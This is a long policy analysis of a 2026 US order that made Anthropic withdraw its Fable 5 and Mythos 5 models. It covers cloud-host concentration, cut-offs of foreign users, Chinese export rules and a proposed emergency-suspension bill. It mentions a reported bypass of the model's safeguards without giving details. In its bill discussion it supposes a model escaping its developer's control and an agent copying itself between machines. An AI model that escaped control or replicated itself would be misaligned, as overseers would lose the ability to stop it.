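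Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shutdown costs users and defenders $100 million and a serious attack would cost $10 billion. The shutdown is worth it if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than one percentage point. If attackers could use another model nine times out of ten, the shutdown would prevent only a tenth of attacks, so the original chance of an attack would have to be above 10%. Officials may reasonably act on a small risk of disaster, but only if the shutdown would reduce that risk.

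Anthropic replied that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such tricks. It also said that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases (Siddiqui, 2026, *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*). That seems right if any bypass justifies a shutdown. The government's case therefore has to depend on what this particular bypass allowed people to do.

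The case for acting before checking the danger also weakens with time. Officials could say on the first evening that they had not had time to check, but by the second week they had had time, and they needed evidence that the danger was real or that Anthropic had not yet fixed it to justify continuing the shutdown. Part of the delay was reasonable, because Anthropic was still working on its new filter for some of that time.

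The public record doesn't show whether the shutdown prevented any attacks. The government has not published its evidence about the group linked to China, and there is no public count of attacks that used Fable 5 before the shutdown, or of attackers who switched to other models during it. There is also no count of the flaws defenders would have found with Mythos 5 in those two weeks. Even a fall in cyberattacks during June would have been hard to interpret, because attackers often wait weeks or months to use a flaw they have found.

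### Narrower steps

The most obvious alternative to a cut-off was to block only the dangerous capability in Fable 5. Anthropic did this with its new filter, but did not bring the model back until nearly three weeks after the order. A filter has to distinguish an attacker asking for a repair from the many programmers who make the same request honestly, and it needs testing before millions of people depend on it.

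Anthropic might have managed a cruder measure that evening, such as sending every programming request to Opus 4.8. That would have removed one of the main reasons to use Fable 5 but kept it available for translation, research and other work. Some attackers could probably have got around the measure by disguising their code as something else. It also would not have complied with Lutnick's letter, which made no exception for harmless uses.

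Limiting access to verified Americans would have matched the order more closely. Forrester argues that Anthropic could have kept the models on for them if it had already had a way to check citizenship. But no company could have collected and verified all the information needed on a Friday evening, because Anthropic's business customers would have had to check their own employees, and the cloud providers that sold the models would have had to do the same with their customers.

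Blocking foreign internet addresses would have been quicker, but R Street Institute notes that people can easily disguise their location and a location check can't identify a foreign engineer in San Francisco. No identity check would have stopped an American from forwarding the model's answers abroad.

Anthropic could have kept Mythos 5 running for its existing partners much more easily. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company split access by risk at launch, so it already had a short list of approved organisations. The obstacle was mostly legal, because the order also covered the partners' foreign staff. Lutnick removed that obstacle for selected organisations two weeks later, and could perhaps have exempted them in his first letter.

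This kind of access has since become fairly normal. By August, both OpenAI and Anthropic required organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A government that wanted a narrow cut-off today could ask both companies to suspend everyone except registered defenders, and they would at least have a list of who had registered.

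Cloud providers would usually find it harder than developers to take steps short of a full cut-off. A provider that offers a model through its own catalogue can limit the model to approved accounts, and may be able to tighten its text filters, but it can't retrain the model if the developer controls the weights. A provider that only rents out machines would usually have to slow or stop everything the developer ran on them.

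## Whether too few companies would hold the power

An order to switch off a model at the cloud would in practice go to very few companies. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Their combined 61% is slightly below the 63% of a year earlier (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025). Over that year the market grew by 55%, to $168 billion a quarter. The other providers are much smaller, with Oracle and Alibaba at 4% each, SpaceX (which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI this year) at 3%, and the specialist AI host CoreWeave at 2%.

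Those figures cover every kind of cloud work, including ordinary websites and storage. For AI data centres, the best estimates are of chip ownership. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies use many of the chips themselves, and Meta has no cloud business, so 71% is not their share of the rental market. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says only that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are "almost certainly" the three largest AI clouds.

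The leading independent developers depend almost completely on these hosts. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips, and OpenAI about 1.7 million. Few hosts could take on a customer that large at short notice.

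### Easy to reach and hard to escape

Having few hosts makes a lawful cut-off more reliable. Suppose each host has a 98% chance of carrying out an order in time, and the danger continues if even one fails. The cut-off would then work about 94% of the time with three hosts and about 55% of the time with 30.

Having few hosts also makes an improper cut-off more likely to succeed. If each host had a 30% chance of giving in to an official's phone call, three hosts would all give in a little under 3% of the time, while 30 hosts would almost never all give in. The 3% figure is probably too low because it assumes the hosts decide independently. All three hyperscalers sell to the Pentagon, so a public threat like Hegseth's in February affects them all at once, and each may be more willing to give in once another has.

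If one company owns half the machines a developer uses, that company alone can force the developer to stop training or to turn customers away, even if the developer keeps its other hosts.

### What the FTC found in the contracts

The danger of misuse grows if the host has its own reasons to help or harm the developer. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer-protection agency, ordered five companies to hand over documents about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

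The report does not assess whether anyone broke the law. The staff blacked out the names in most of the internal documents, so many findings apply only to "at least one" partnership. Two commissioners partly dissented (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The UK's competition authority had also looked into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and closed both cases.

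In these deals, the host invests in the developer, which promises to spend much of the money on the host's cloud. One host noted in an internal document that this carried little risk, because it could resell the machines or use them itself if the developer ran out of money. A host's investment is therefore a weaker guarantee of its loyalty to the developer than it looks, at least while other customers are waiting for chips.

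The hosts also learn a lot about companies they compete with. All three train their own models. At least one could see how many customers its partner had, and at least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. One described a partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. The owner of a model catalogue can also see how much customers use each model, including those from developers it has no stake in.

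Moving AI models to another cloud provider is slow. Amazon and Google each design AI chips that customers can use only through that company's cloud, and software written for one kind of chip may need rewriting for another. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's Azure in July 2019, and changes in its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later.

These findings concern competition, and the staff did not consider government requests, but the findings suggest how a host might respond to such a request. It could cut off a rival's model too quickly, or be slow to report a flaw in a model it has invested in. It would also know enough about the developer's business to time a complaint to hurt the developer.

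### Amazon in June 2026

Amazon had nearly all of these roles when it warned officials about Fable 5. According to the investment firm InterCapital, it had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and in April had committed up to $25 billion more, while Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Amazon sold Claude through Bedrock, worked with Anthropic on the design of its chips and had its own Nova models. FTC staff cited reports that it was also using Claude in its Alexa voice assistant.

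Amazon's stake apparently gave it no vote, so it could not have outvoted Anthropic's management over Fable 5. The FTC staff cite reports that Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its stock-market listing, describes the owners of such shares as mainly "strategic business partners". Amazon's influence came from its machines, its contracts and its access to officials.

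How Amazon used that access is only partly public. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to senior officials. The report relies on one unnamed person, who described Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
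|---|---|
| Amazon wrote a report on a way around Fable 5's safeguards | Katie Moussouris, by name, after reading it |
| A "trusted partner" of both sides found the bypass | David Sacks, by name, though he did not identify the partner |
| Jassy raised concerns with senior officials | One unnamed person, to Reuters |
| The government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model | One unnamed source, to Politico |
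| Amazon's warning led to the order | Unnamed sources; Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation |

Accounts also differ on which model was involved. The risk-analysis firm RANE links the bypass to Mythos 5, while Anthropic described a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The difference may only be loose wording, since the two are the same model and a user who got past Fable's safeguards would have something closer to Mythos.

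One interpretation is that Amazon disclosed a danger responsibly. A company that sells a model to thousands of businesses has good reason to test it, and to tell someone if a safeguard against hacking fails. Amazon's financial interests mostly favoured staying silent. Fortune (2026) had reported on 4 June that Anthropic, last valued at $965 billion, had confidentially filed to go public, and that Amazon and Google in particular stood to gain. A government crackdown a week later put some of that gain at risk and removed a new product from Amazon's own catalogue. Customers who lost Fable 5 also had little reason to switch to Amazon's models, since Amazon's in-house AI lab appears much less advanced than Google's or Meta's, according to Epoch AI.

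The less flattering interpretation is that Amazon gained leverage over a competitor, whether or not it wanted Fable 5 shut down. Anthropic now knows that one of its main suppliers can take a complaint to the top of the government, and may remember that the next time they negotiate over chips or prices. It would matter a lot whether Amazon told Anthropic first and gave it time to respond, as security researchers usually do when they find a flaw in someone else's product.

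The first interpretation fits the known facts better. Amazon had a lot to lose, other companies reportedly raised concerns too, and no public evidence shows that Amazon asked for a shutdown rather than a repair. But those other companies are unnamed, and a competitor with no shares in Anthropic would have had more to gain from complaining than Amazon did. A future warning could come from a host that has its own strong model and no stake in the developer. The public might again know only that a technically credible company made a private call and the government then issued an order.

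### Separating clouds from models

Structural separation is the most direct remedy for the conflict of interest. Ramzanali's essay in Issues in Science and Technology proposes making Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell their cloud businesses. He cites older laws, such as those that kept banks out of commerce, and adds that some investors think the clouds would be worth more on their own. An independent AWS would have no model to favour. If it also had to sell its shares in developers, it would have no investment to protect by keeping quiet about a flaw in their models.

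Separation would not increase the number of hosts. Three independent clouds would still have 61% of the market, and an official could still make requests to the same three companies. A law that named only those three would also not cover SpaceX, which trains its own models and now rents computing power to Anthropic and Google.

Developers might lose a source of money as well. FTC staff found that cloud companies were by far the largest source of funding and computing for the developers they studied. Anthropic could probably manage without their investment now, but a start-up would find it harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it.

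Separating cloud businesses from AI development would barely weaken a safety cut-off, because whoever owned the machines could still shut them down. But the owners would probably have less expertise. Amazon could test Fable 5 partly because it employs AI researchers, and a company that only rented out machines might employ fewer.

### Making it easier to leave

Ramzanali wants to ban charges for taking data out of a cloud. He also wants hosts to transfer the data promptly and to adopt open standards that let different clouds work together. He compares this to the 1996 US law that let people keep their phone numbers when they changed phone companies.

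The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, already regulates switching between cloud providers. Customers can start a switch with at most two months' notice, and the old provider normally has 30 days to complete it. As adopted, the Act also bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. In the United Kingdom, the competition authority's cloud investigation ended in July 2025 with a recommendation to consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow the authority to impose rules on each company. The recommendation itself placed no new obligations on either company.

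Such rules help a developer that plans to leave because it distrusts its host. They help much less if the host cuts the developer off without warning, and even with free data transfers, the developer may have to rewrite its software for another company's chips. The rules would therefore weaken a safety cut-off only slightly. A developer dropped by one host could resume elsewhere somewhat sooner, but an order to the developer or to every host would work as before.

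Running a model on several clouds at once gives faster protection. Anthropic deliberately spreads its computing across AWS, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. If one dropped it, the others could keep part of the service running, but they might not have room for all of it. Morningstar's analyst distinguishes between capacity that a developer has under contract and capacity that already has power and permits. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, but much of that would presumably be no use in the first week after a cutoff. Smaller developers may not be able to afford a second host, or the engineers to keep their software working on several kinds of chip.

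Hosting a model on several clouds would weaken a safety cut-off more than separation or switching rules would. No single host could stop the model, so a regulator would have to get all of them to act, and each extra data centre holding the weights would be another place to steal them from. A cut-off would still be workable with four or five hosts under clear legal orders, but much less so if it relied on one alert company acting by itself.

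Developers could go further and buy their own machines. xAI owned most of the computing power it used even before SpaceX bought the company, and Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI and Anthropic want to invest in their own and that Anthropic plans to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. If a developer runs everything in its own data centres, there is no host for an official to pressure, or for a regulator to turn to when the developer refuses an order or can't be reached. This change would harm a safety cut-off more than any of the others, and developers could make it without a new law.

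### Public computing capacity

A government could also build data centres and rent them to researchers and small developers on published terms, so that a private host's refusal would not end their work. It would struggle to supply a frontier developer this way. JUPITER, a public supercomputer that opened in Germany in 2025, has about 24,000 chips roughly comparable to the H100, or around 2% of what Anthropic was using at the end of that year.

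Publicly owned computing capacity would also give officials more direct control, since they would not have to persuade a company to cut off a customer. But in the United States, a developer that lost access because of its views could sue the public host under the First Amendment, which it generally cannot do with a private host such as AWS. Safety cut-offs would be no weaker, because the government would own the machines and could set the conditions for stopping a model before anyone ran one there.

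## Whether one government may cut off users in other countries

Most companies behind the leading hosted models are based in the United States. If a US official orders one of them to stop a service, customers in Paris or Tokyo can lose it too, whatever their own governments think. Anthropic's customers abroad lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 this way in June 2026.

### How an order travels abroad

A government order binds the company, which controls its service wherever its customers live. A US parent company can close accounts from its own offices, stop sending software updates and instruct its Irish or Japanese subsidiary to comply. If the subsidiary refuses, US authorities can still penalise the parent.

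In June, a US order aimed at foreign users stopped Anthropic's top models for everyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, attributes this to shared hosting.

Users abroad have few ways to object. Contracts such as AWS's let the provider end a service to comply with the law. In 2020 the US Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution, so a foreign customer would struggle to bring the free-speech claim that an American developer could. The customer could still argue that the official who issued the order had exceeded his powers, but an American court would have to rule before the government lifted the order.

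A court in the user's country usually cannot give orders to the US Commerce Department, but it can order the company's local subsidiary to act, and the subsidiary may then have to break one country's law to obey another's. The European Union's "blocking statute" addresses such conflicts by forbidding European companies to comply with certain foreign laws, mainly US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It covers only laws the EU has listed, and a company that follows it still faces penalties under the foreign law.

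Two disputes in 2025 tested how much discretion a provider has. Both involved Microsoft's office software, and in one the sanctions came from Europe.

### The prosecutor's email account

In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions against the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister. The order named the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, and barred Americans and American companies from providing services to him. Trump argued that the court had no jurisdiction over the United States or Israel because neither is a member. The court condemned the order as an attack on its independence.

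That May, the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself. By both accounts Khan lost his Microsoft email, but Microsoft presented this as a step it had worked through with the court.

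US sanctions bind an American provider even when the customer is an international court in the Netherlands, and breaking them can be a crime. Once Trump had named Khan, Microsoft had little choice about complying, but it had more choice about how broadly to apply the order, and it kept serving the rest of the court. When the United States sanctioned four of the court's judges in June 2025, Microsoft told the New York Times that it had not suspended their accounts and that it had changed its policies to protect customers in such situations. The judges faced much the same legal restrictions as Khan, so Microsoft may have had more choice about disconnecting him than it first seemed.

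The court did not want to rely on Microsoft's discretion. In October 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a publicly owned German company.

### An Indian refinery and European sanctions

Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest oil refineries. The Russian state oil company Rosneft owns about 49% of Nayara, and on 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned the company as part of a package aimed at Russia's oil income. Four days later Microsoft suspended the services it provided to Nayara, including email and Teams, its software for meetings and messages.

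Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, saying that Microsoft had cut it off without notice and kept it from its own data even though it had paid for its licences. It also argued that the sanctions came only from the EU, so neither US nor Indian law required an American company to stop serving an Indian one. Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them, before the court had ruled, and the case ended. Microsoft said it was committed to its customers in India and was discussing continuity of service for Nayara with the EU.

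Microsoft never gave a detailed public explanation of the suspension. EU sanctions bind its European subsidiaries and staff, so it has a legal reason to take them seriously. But it quickly restored service, which suggests that it had some choice under the law, or at least that it had first read the sanctions more broadly than necessary. A large provider may read sanctions broadly because the penalty for breaking them is much larger than the income from one customer.

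Nayara was also better placed than most foreign users of Fable 5, because Microsoft does a lot of business in India, an Indian court could make orders against it there, and no US official had told it to stop serving Nayara. If the United States had imposed the sanctions, the same lawsuit would have put Microsoft in a much harder position.

### How allies reacted to the June shutdown

On 14 June 2026, two days after the order against Anthropic, the European Commission said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but called them a shared challenge (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission had presented a package of technological sovereignty measures only days earlier, but Szczepanski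 thought Europe had plenty of strategies and too few technological results (Szczepanski, 2026, *Fable 5*).

The EU then held talks with the White House about regaining access. When Britain asked for an exemption, the White House told it there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The article lists NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the organisations that lost access. It also describes ENISA's access to Mythos as still being negotiated a few days before the order, so the agency may have lost a tool it had been promised rather than one it was already using.

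French politicians from opposing parties reacted similarly. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, records that Jordan Bardella, on the far right, called for support for the French developer Mistral, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." The MP Philippe Latombe said the shutdown proved that Washington had a kill switch and would use it against Europe.

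Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disagrees with Latombe. Officials reportedly wanted the models withdrawn from everyone, so he thinks the order singled out foreigners only because export law does. He compares this with the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption but let Americans use it freely at home.

This convincingly answers the charge that Washington was targeting Europe, but it may not reassure Europeans much. The order still spared Americans, and the refusal to Britain suggests that officials would not have made exceptions for close allies. Christakis himself calls nationality a strange filter for danger. The order cut off a French engineer defending a hospital but did not apply to an American criminal.

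### What governments and customers did next

European experts disagreed about the remedy. According to The Decoder, a German technology news site, some wanted a huge joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure its access through contracts and trade policy. The European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026) called for an immediate summit on AI sovereignty. *Dependence Day?* (2026), by France's official advisory body on AI, the French AI and Digital Council, describes the shutdown as a significant step towards normalising cut-offs of foreign services.

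These were mostly proposals, and a new frontier developer or data centre takes years to build. Contract terms can change sooner. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe, and to write that promise into its contracts with European governments. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and name European partners that could take over if necessary. A provider bound by such a clause would probably still have to obey the order while the case continued, and the June shutdown lasted only eighteen days.

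Indian and Japanese customers lost the models along with everyone else. Beijing responded to the new American models by considering how to protect its own. By early July Chinese officials had spent about a month discussing limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026). The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) links the talks to Chinese concern about models such as Mythos. A European company that left Claude for a Chinese developer's online service might therefore still risk being cut off by a foreign government.

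### What a local data centre protects

American companies now sell foreign governments "sovereign" AI, which usually means that the computers and data stay in the customer's country. Chang (2026), in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, describes a Stanford University report on offers from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stanford researchers argue that these offers give a country more control over where the system runs and which law applies, but not over the underlying technology.

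Local hosting lets a national regulator inspect the building, puts machines and staff within reach of a local court, and keeps the service running if an undersea cable breaks. It gives much less protection against an order to the provider's American parent company. Microsoft's legal director in France admitted a similar limit in June 2025, when he told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French data without French approval.

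| Arrangement | What a US order could do | What the customer would still have |
|---|---|---|
| A US company runs its closed model from the United States | Stop the service at once | Nothing, unless it has a second supplier |
| The same company runs the model from a data centre in the customer's country | Stop the service by binding the parent | Possible help from a local court |
| A local company runs a licensed US model on its own machines | End the licence, updates and support | A working copy, perhaps without permission to use it |
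| A local company runs an open-weight model on its own machines | Restrict future chips and new US models | The current model, for as long as the machines last |

Having the weights, machines and staff to run a model locally matters more than the owner's nationality. Few American developers will hand over the weights of their best closed models, and export controls could stop any that are willing. For most countries, open-weight models are the more realistic backup. In December 2026, the best of these were about three months behind the best closed models, a gap that a hospital or ministry could probably tolerate in a backup.

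Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, though, and that is why American politicians worry about them.

### Chinese models on American clouds

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Most companies cannot run a model that large themselves, so its customers are likely to need a cloud provider. By the end of that month, Microsoft's customers could use it on Foundry through the American hosting company Fireworks AI, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026).

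In August Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host its K3 model directly, and wanted up to 30% of the revenue (China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026)). A month earlier Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened the company with sanctions; Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance (China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026)). Nearly 200 US start-ups asked the government not to cut off Chinese open models, according to the state-run People's Daily Online's *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026).

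Sanctions would probably end any revenue-sharing deal, because American hosts could no longer pay Moonshot. Their effect on a host that had downloaded the weights without paying anyone is less certain. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to listed companies. The listing does not by itself stop an American from running Z.ai's models.

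On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on these models. The two Republican chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace such equipment. The chairmen think models will be harder to remove, because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

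Their case studies show that such use has become ordinary. Airbnb and DoorDash both use Chinese models, and neither had paid a Chinese developer. Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States, where an assistant handles about 80,000 customer exchanges a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one built into a larger system might take up to six months.

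The chairmen make 12 recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of them, including a standard for recording where a model comes from and an "AI bill of materials" naming the models inside a product. The recommendations would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. According to Bot Mutiny, the federal ban would allow a few waivers.

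None of this would make a host remove Qwen for an ordinary business. A host with federal contracts would have to keep Chinese models out of that work, and customers would presumably expect its catalogue to identify models built on Chinese ones. Those models could be hard to identify. Anysphere's coding tool Cursor used a model based on one of Moonshot's, and the public learned of it only after an independent developer recognised the original. A host that rents out bare machines usually cannot see which model is running, so the duty to report would have to fall on the customer.

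The Trump administration was considering an even lighter rule that month. Companies would have to publicly disclose that they use Chinese models, but would face no new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Top House Republicans urge Trump to back cheaper US AI models* (2026). An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, suggests that Congress should also consider how much liability to place on sites that distribute open-weight models. Liability could have a stronger effect than disclosure, since a cautious host might drop every Chinese model to avoid lawsuits.

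The Chinese government cannot switch off the copy of Qwen that Airbnb runs in the United States, although the US government could order the American host to stop running it. The chairmen worry about other risks of dependence, such as hidden behaviour in the models and licences that become more expensive after companies have adopted the models. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

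### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's government proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban some exports completely, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents built for defence or central government work (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)). Companies could still export technologies on the restricted list with a licence. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country.

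China's draft export controls cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also exempts technology that open-source releases have already made public. The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters have had to register some transfers since the day the draft appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

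Under the Chinese draft, a German firm could send prompts to a restricted model in Shanghai without anyone needing an export licence. If a cloud provider ran the same model in Frankfurt, the developer might need one. Lutnick's June order, at least as Anthropic understood it, treated a foreigner's prompt as something that needs a licence. The Chinese approach fits the ordinary meaning of "export" better. It is also far easier for a developer to apply, because the developer knows where it has sent its weights but often doesn't know who is sending prompts.

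The exemption also suits Beijing. It lets Chinese companies earn money abroad while their most sensitive models stay on machines that Chinese officials can reach. It does not guarantee that foreign users will keep access, since officials could still stop a service by other means, and in July they were discussing limits on foreign access. Foreign customers who already have the weights of a released model have the most protection.

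### The home state's claim and its limits

One argument for letting a state control technology made on its soil is that the state is responsible for it. The developer's own government is usually the only one that can inspect its work, question its staff and punish it for disobeying. If a model helps people break into banks abroad, other countries will ask why that government did nothing. In September and October 2026, for example, someone breached several South Korean financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool and a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. States already control exports of weapons and other dangerous technology without asking the buyers' governments for permission, and requiring every affected country to agree would be too slow in an emergency. Christakis notes that European authorities would also have come under pressure to act if they had received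 a credible warning about a model.

This argument is strongest before a model goes on sale, because withholding a new model leaves foreign users roughly where they were. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and companies rely on harms people who cannot vote in the government's elections, had no chance to see its evidence and will find it very hard to sue. The Trump administration has also encouraged that reliance by promoting exports of American AI to allies since 2025.

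Frequent cut-offs could also weaken the control that makes them possible. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy argues that customers trust American technology partly because they believe its makers are free of government influence. She was writing about the Pentagon dispute, when using Claude exposed defence contractors to a risk that using Chinese open-weight models did not. Foreign customers could draw the same lesson from what happened in June. If they move to open-weight models on their own machines, a later US order will not reach them, even when the danger is real and their own governments would have supported the order.

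## What rules a legitimate cut-off would need

Most critics of the June order accepted that a government may sometimes have to stop a dangerous model, but they objected to how this government did it. Anthropic asked for a legal process "grounded in technical facts". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quoted the company with approval and complained that nobody had seen the order coming. Supporters of tougher regulation want fixed rules too. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked the Senate for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits of advanced models.

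Put together, the complaints about June and the proposals for new laws suggest nine safeguards:

- A named official with legal authority signs a written order. The recipient can then check which law it rests on, and everyone knows who is responsible.
- The official states the evidence, so that the developer can repair the fault or show that the evidence is wrong.
- The order covers no more than it must. If blocking one kind of request would remove the danger, people with other uses should keep the model.
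- The order expires on a fixed date unless the official makes a fresh case, because evidence gets old and developers fix things.
- A judge, or someone else outside the official's department, can review the order within days. A mistaken order does much of its damage early.
- Officials treat comparable models alike or explain the difference. Otherwise they can punish a company they dislike, and attackers can switch to a rival's model.
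- Users learn what has stopped and for how long, so that a hospital can decide whether to wait or move to another model.
- The government later publishes the order and its reasons, even if it had to keep them secret at first.
- The law protects a host that obeys the order in good faith, and does not punish one that promptly asks a court to check it.

### A bill with most of these safeguards

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Section 8 of the July text sets out an emergency power in unusual detail (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Some of that detail may have changed, since Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement of an updated bill on 19 November.

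Under the proposal described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That term means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The summary lists three ways a model could do this: helping to develop weapons, including cyber weapons, with assistance that is not otherwise public; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

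That test would leave part of the argument about Fable 5 unsettled. Anthropic said other public models could find the same software flaws. This seems to favour the company, because the bill counts help with a weapon only if the help is "not publicly available". But a separate exemption for public information applies only when people can find the information somewhere other than an AI model, which seems to favour the government. A court might have to decide whether dangerous help is publicly available if a rival chatbot provides it.

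The bill handles narrow targeting well. The Secretary could restrict a model for certain people, uses or channels of access, or only while a particular safeguard is missing. In June, such an order might have covered only programming requests. The Secretary would also have to state what would end the order and describe any repair that would remove the danger. If a developer applied to have the order lifted, the Secretary would have 14 days to answer.

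Developers have to prepare for narrow orders in advance. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a separate proposal that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The ability to slow a model gives officials a milder option than stopping it. It would not have helped Anthropic check its users' nationality on 12 June, because that also requires records of who the users are.

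The rule on evidence is weaker than it looks. Before making a full finding, the Secretary must apply any relevant test methods that he or she has published. This requirement has no effect if the Secretary has published none, which gives him or her some reason not to publish any.

The bill would also give officials a more formal source of warnings than the calls they received on 11 June. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, called an independent verification organisation. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. Hosts such as Amazon could still telephone, but officials could compare their warnings with the view of an auditor who had seen the developer's unredacted records. The developer would pay the auditor, which is presumably why the bill requires a yearly report on the auditors' independence.

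### Speed against proof

If officials had to prove their case before cutting off an AI agent that is copying itself from one company's machines to another's, they might miss the only hours in which a cut-off could work. The usual answer is to allow a short emergency order immediately, review it afterwards, and require more proof the longer the order lasts.

The July bill follows that plan. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without a technical assessment. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first. The Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too close, but would have to explain why in writing. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a full written finding, last 90 days, and be renewable only on new findings. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order against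 the same conduct unless the facts had materially changed.

This answers the objection well for the first day. The Secretary would need only a signed order and a preliminary reason to stop the model. On 12 June, officials produced a formal letter within hours, even though they had no procedure for doing so.

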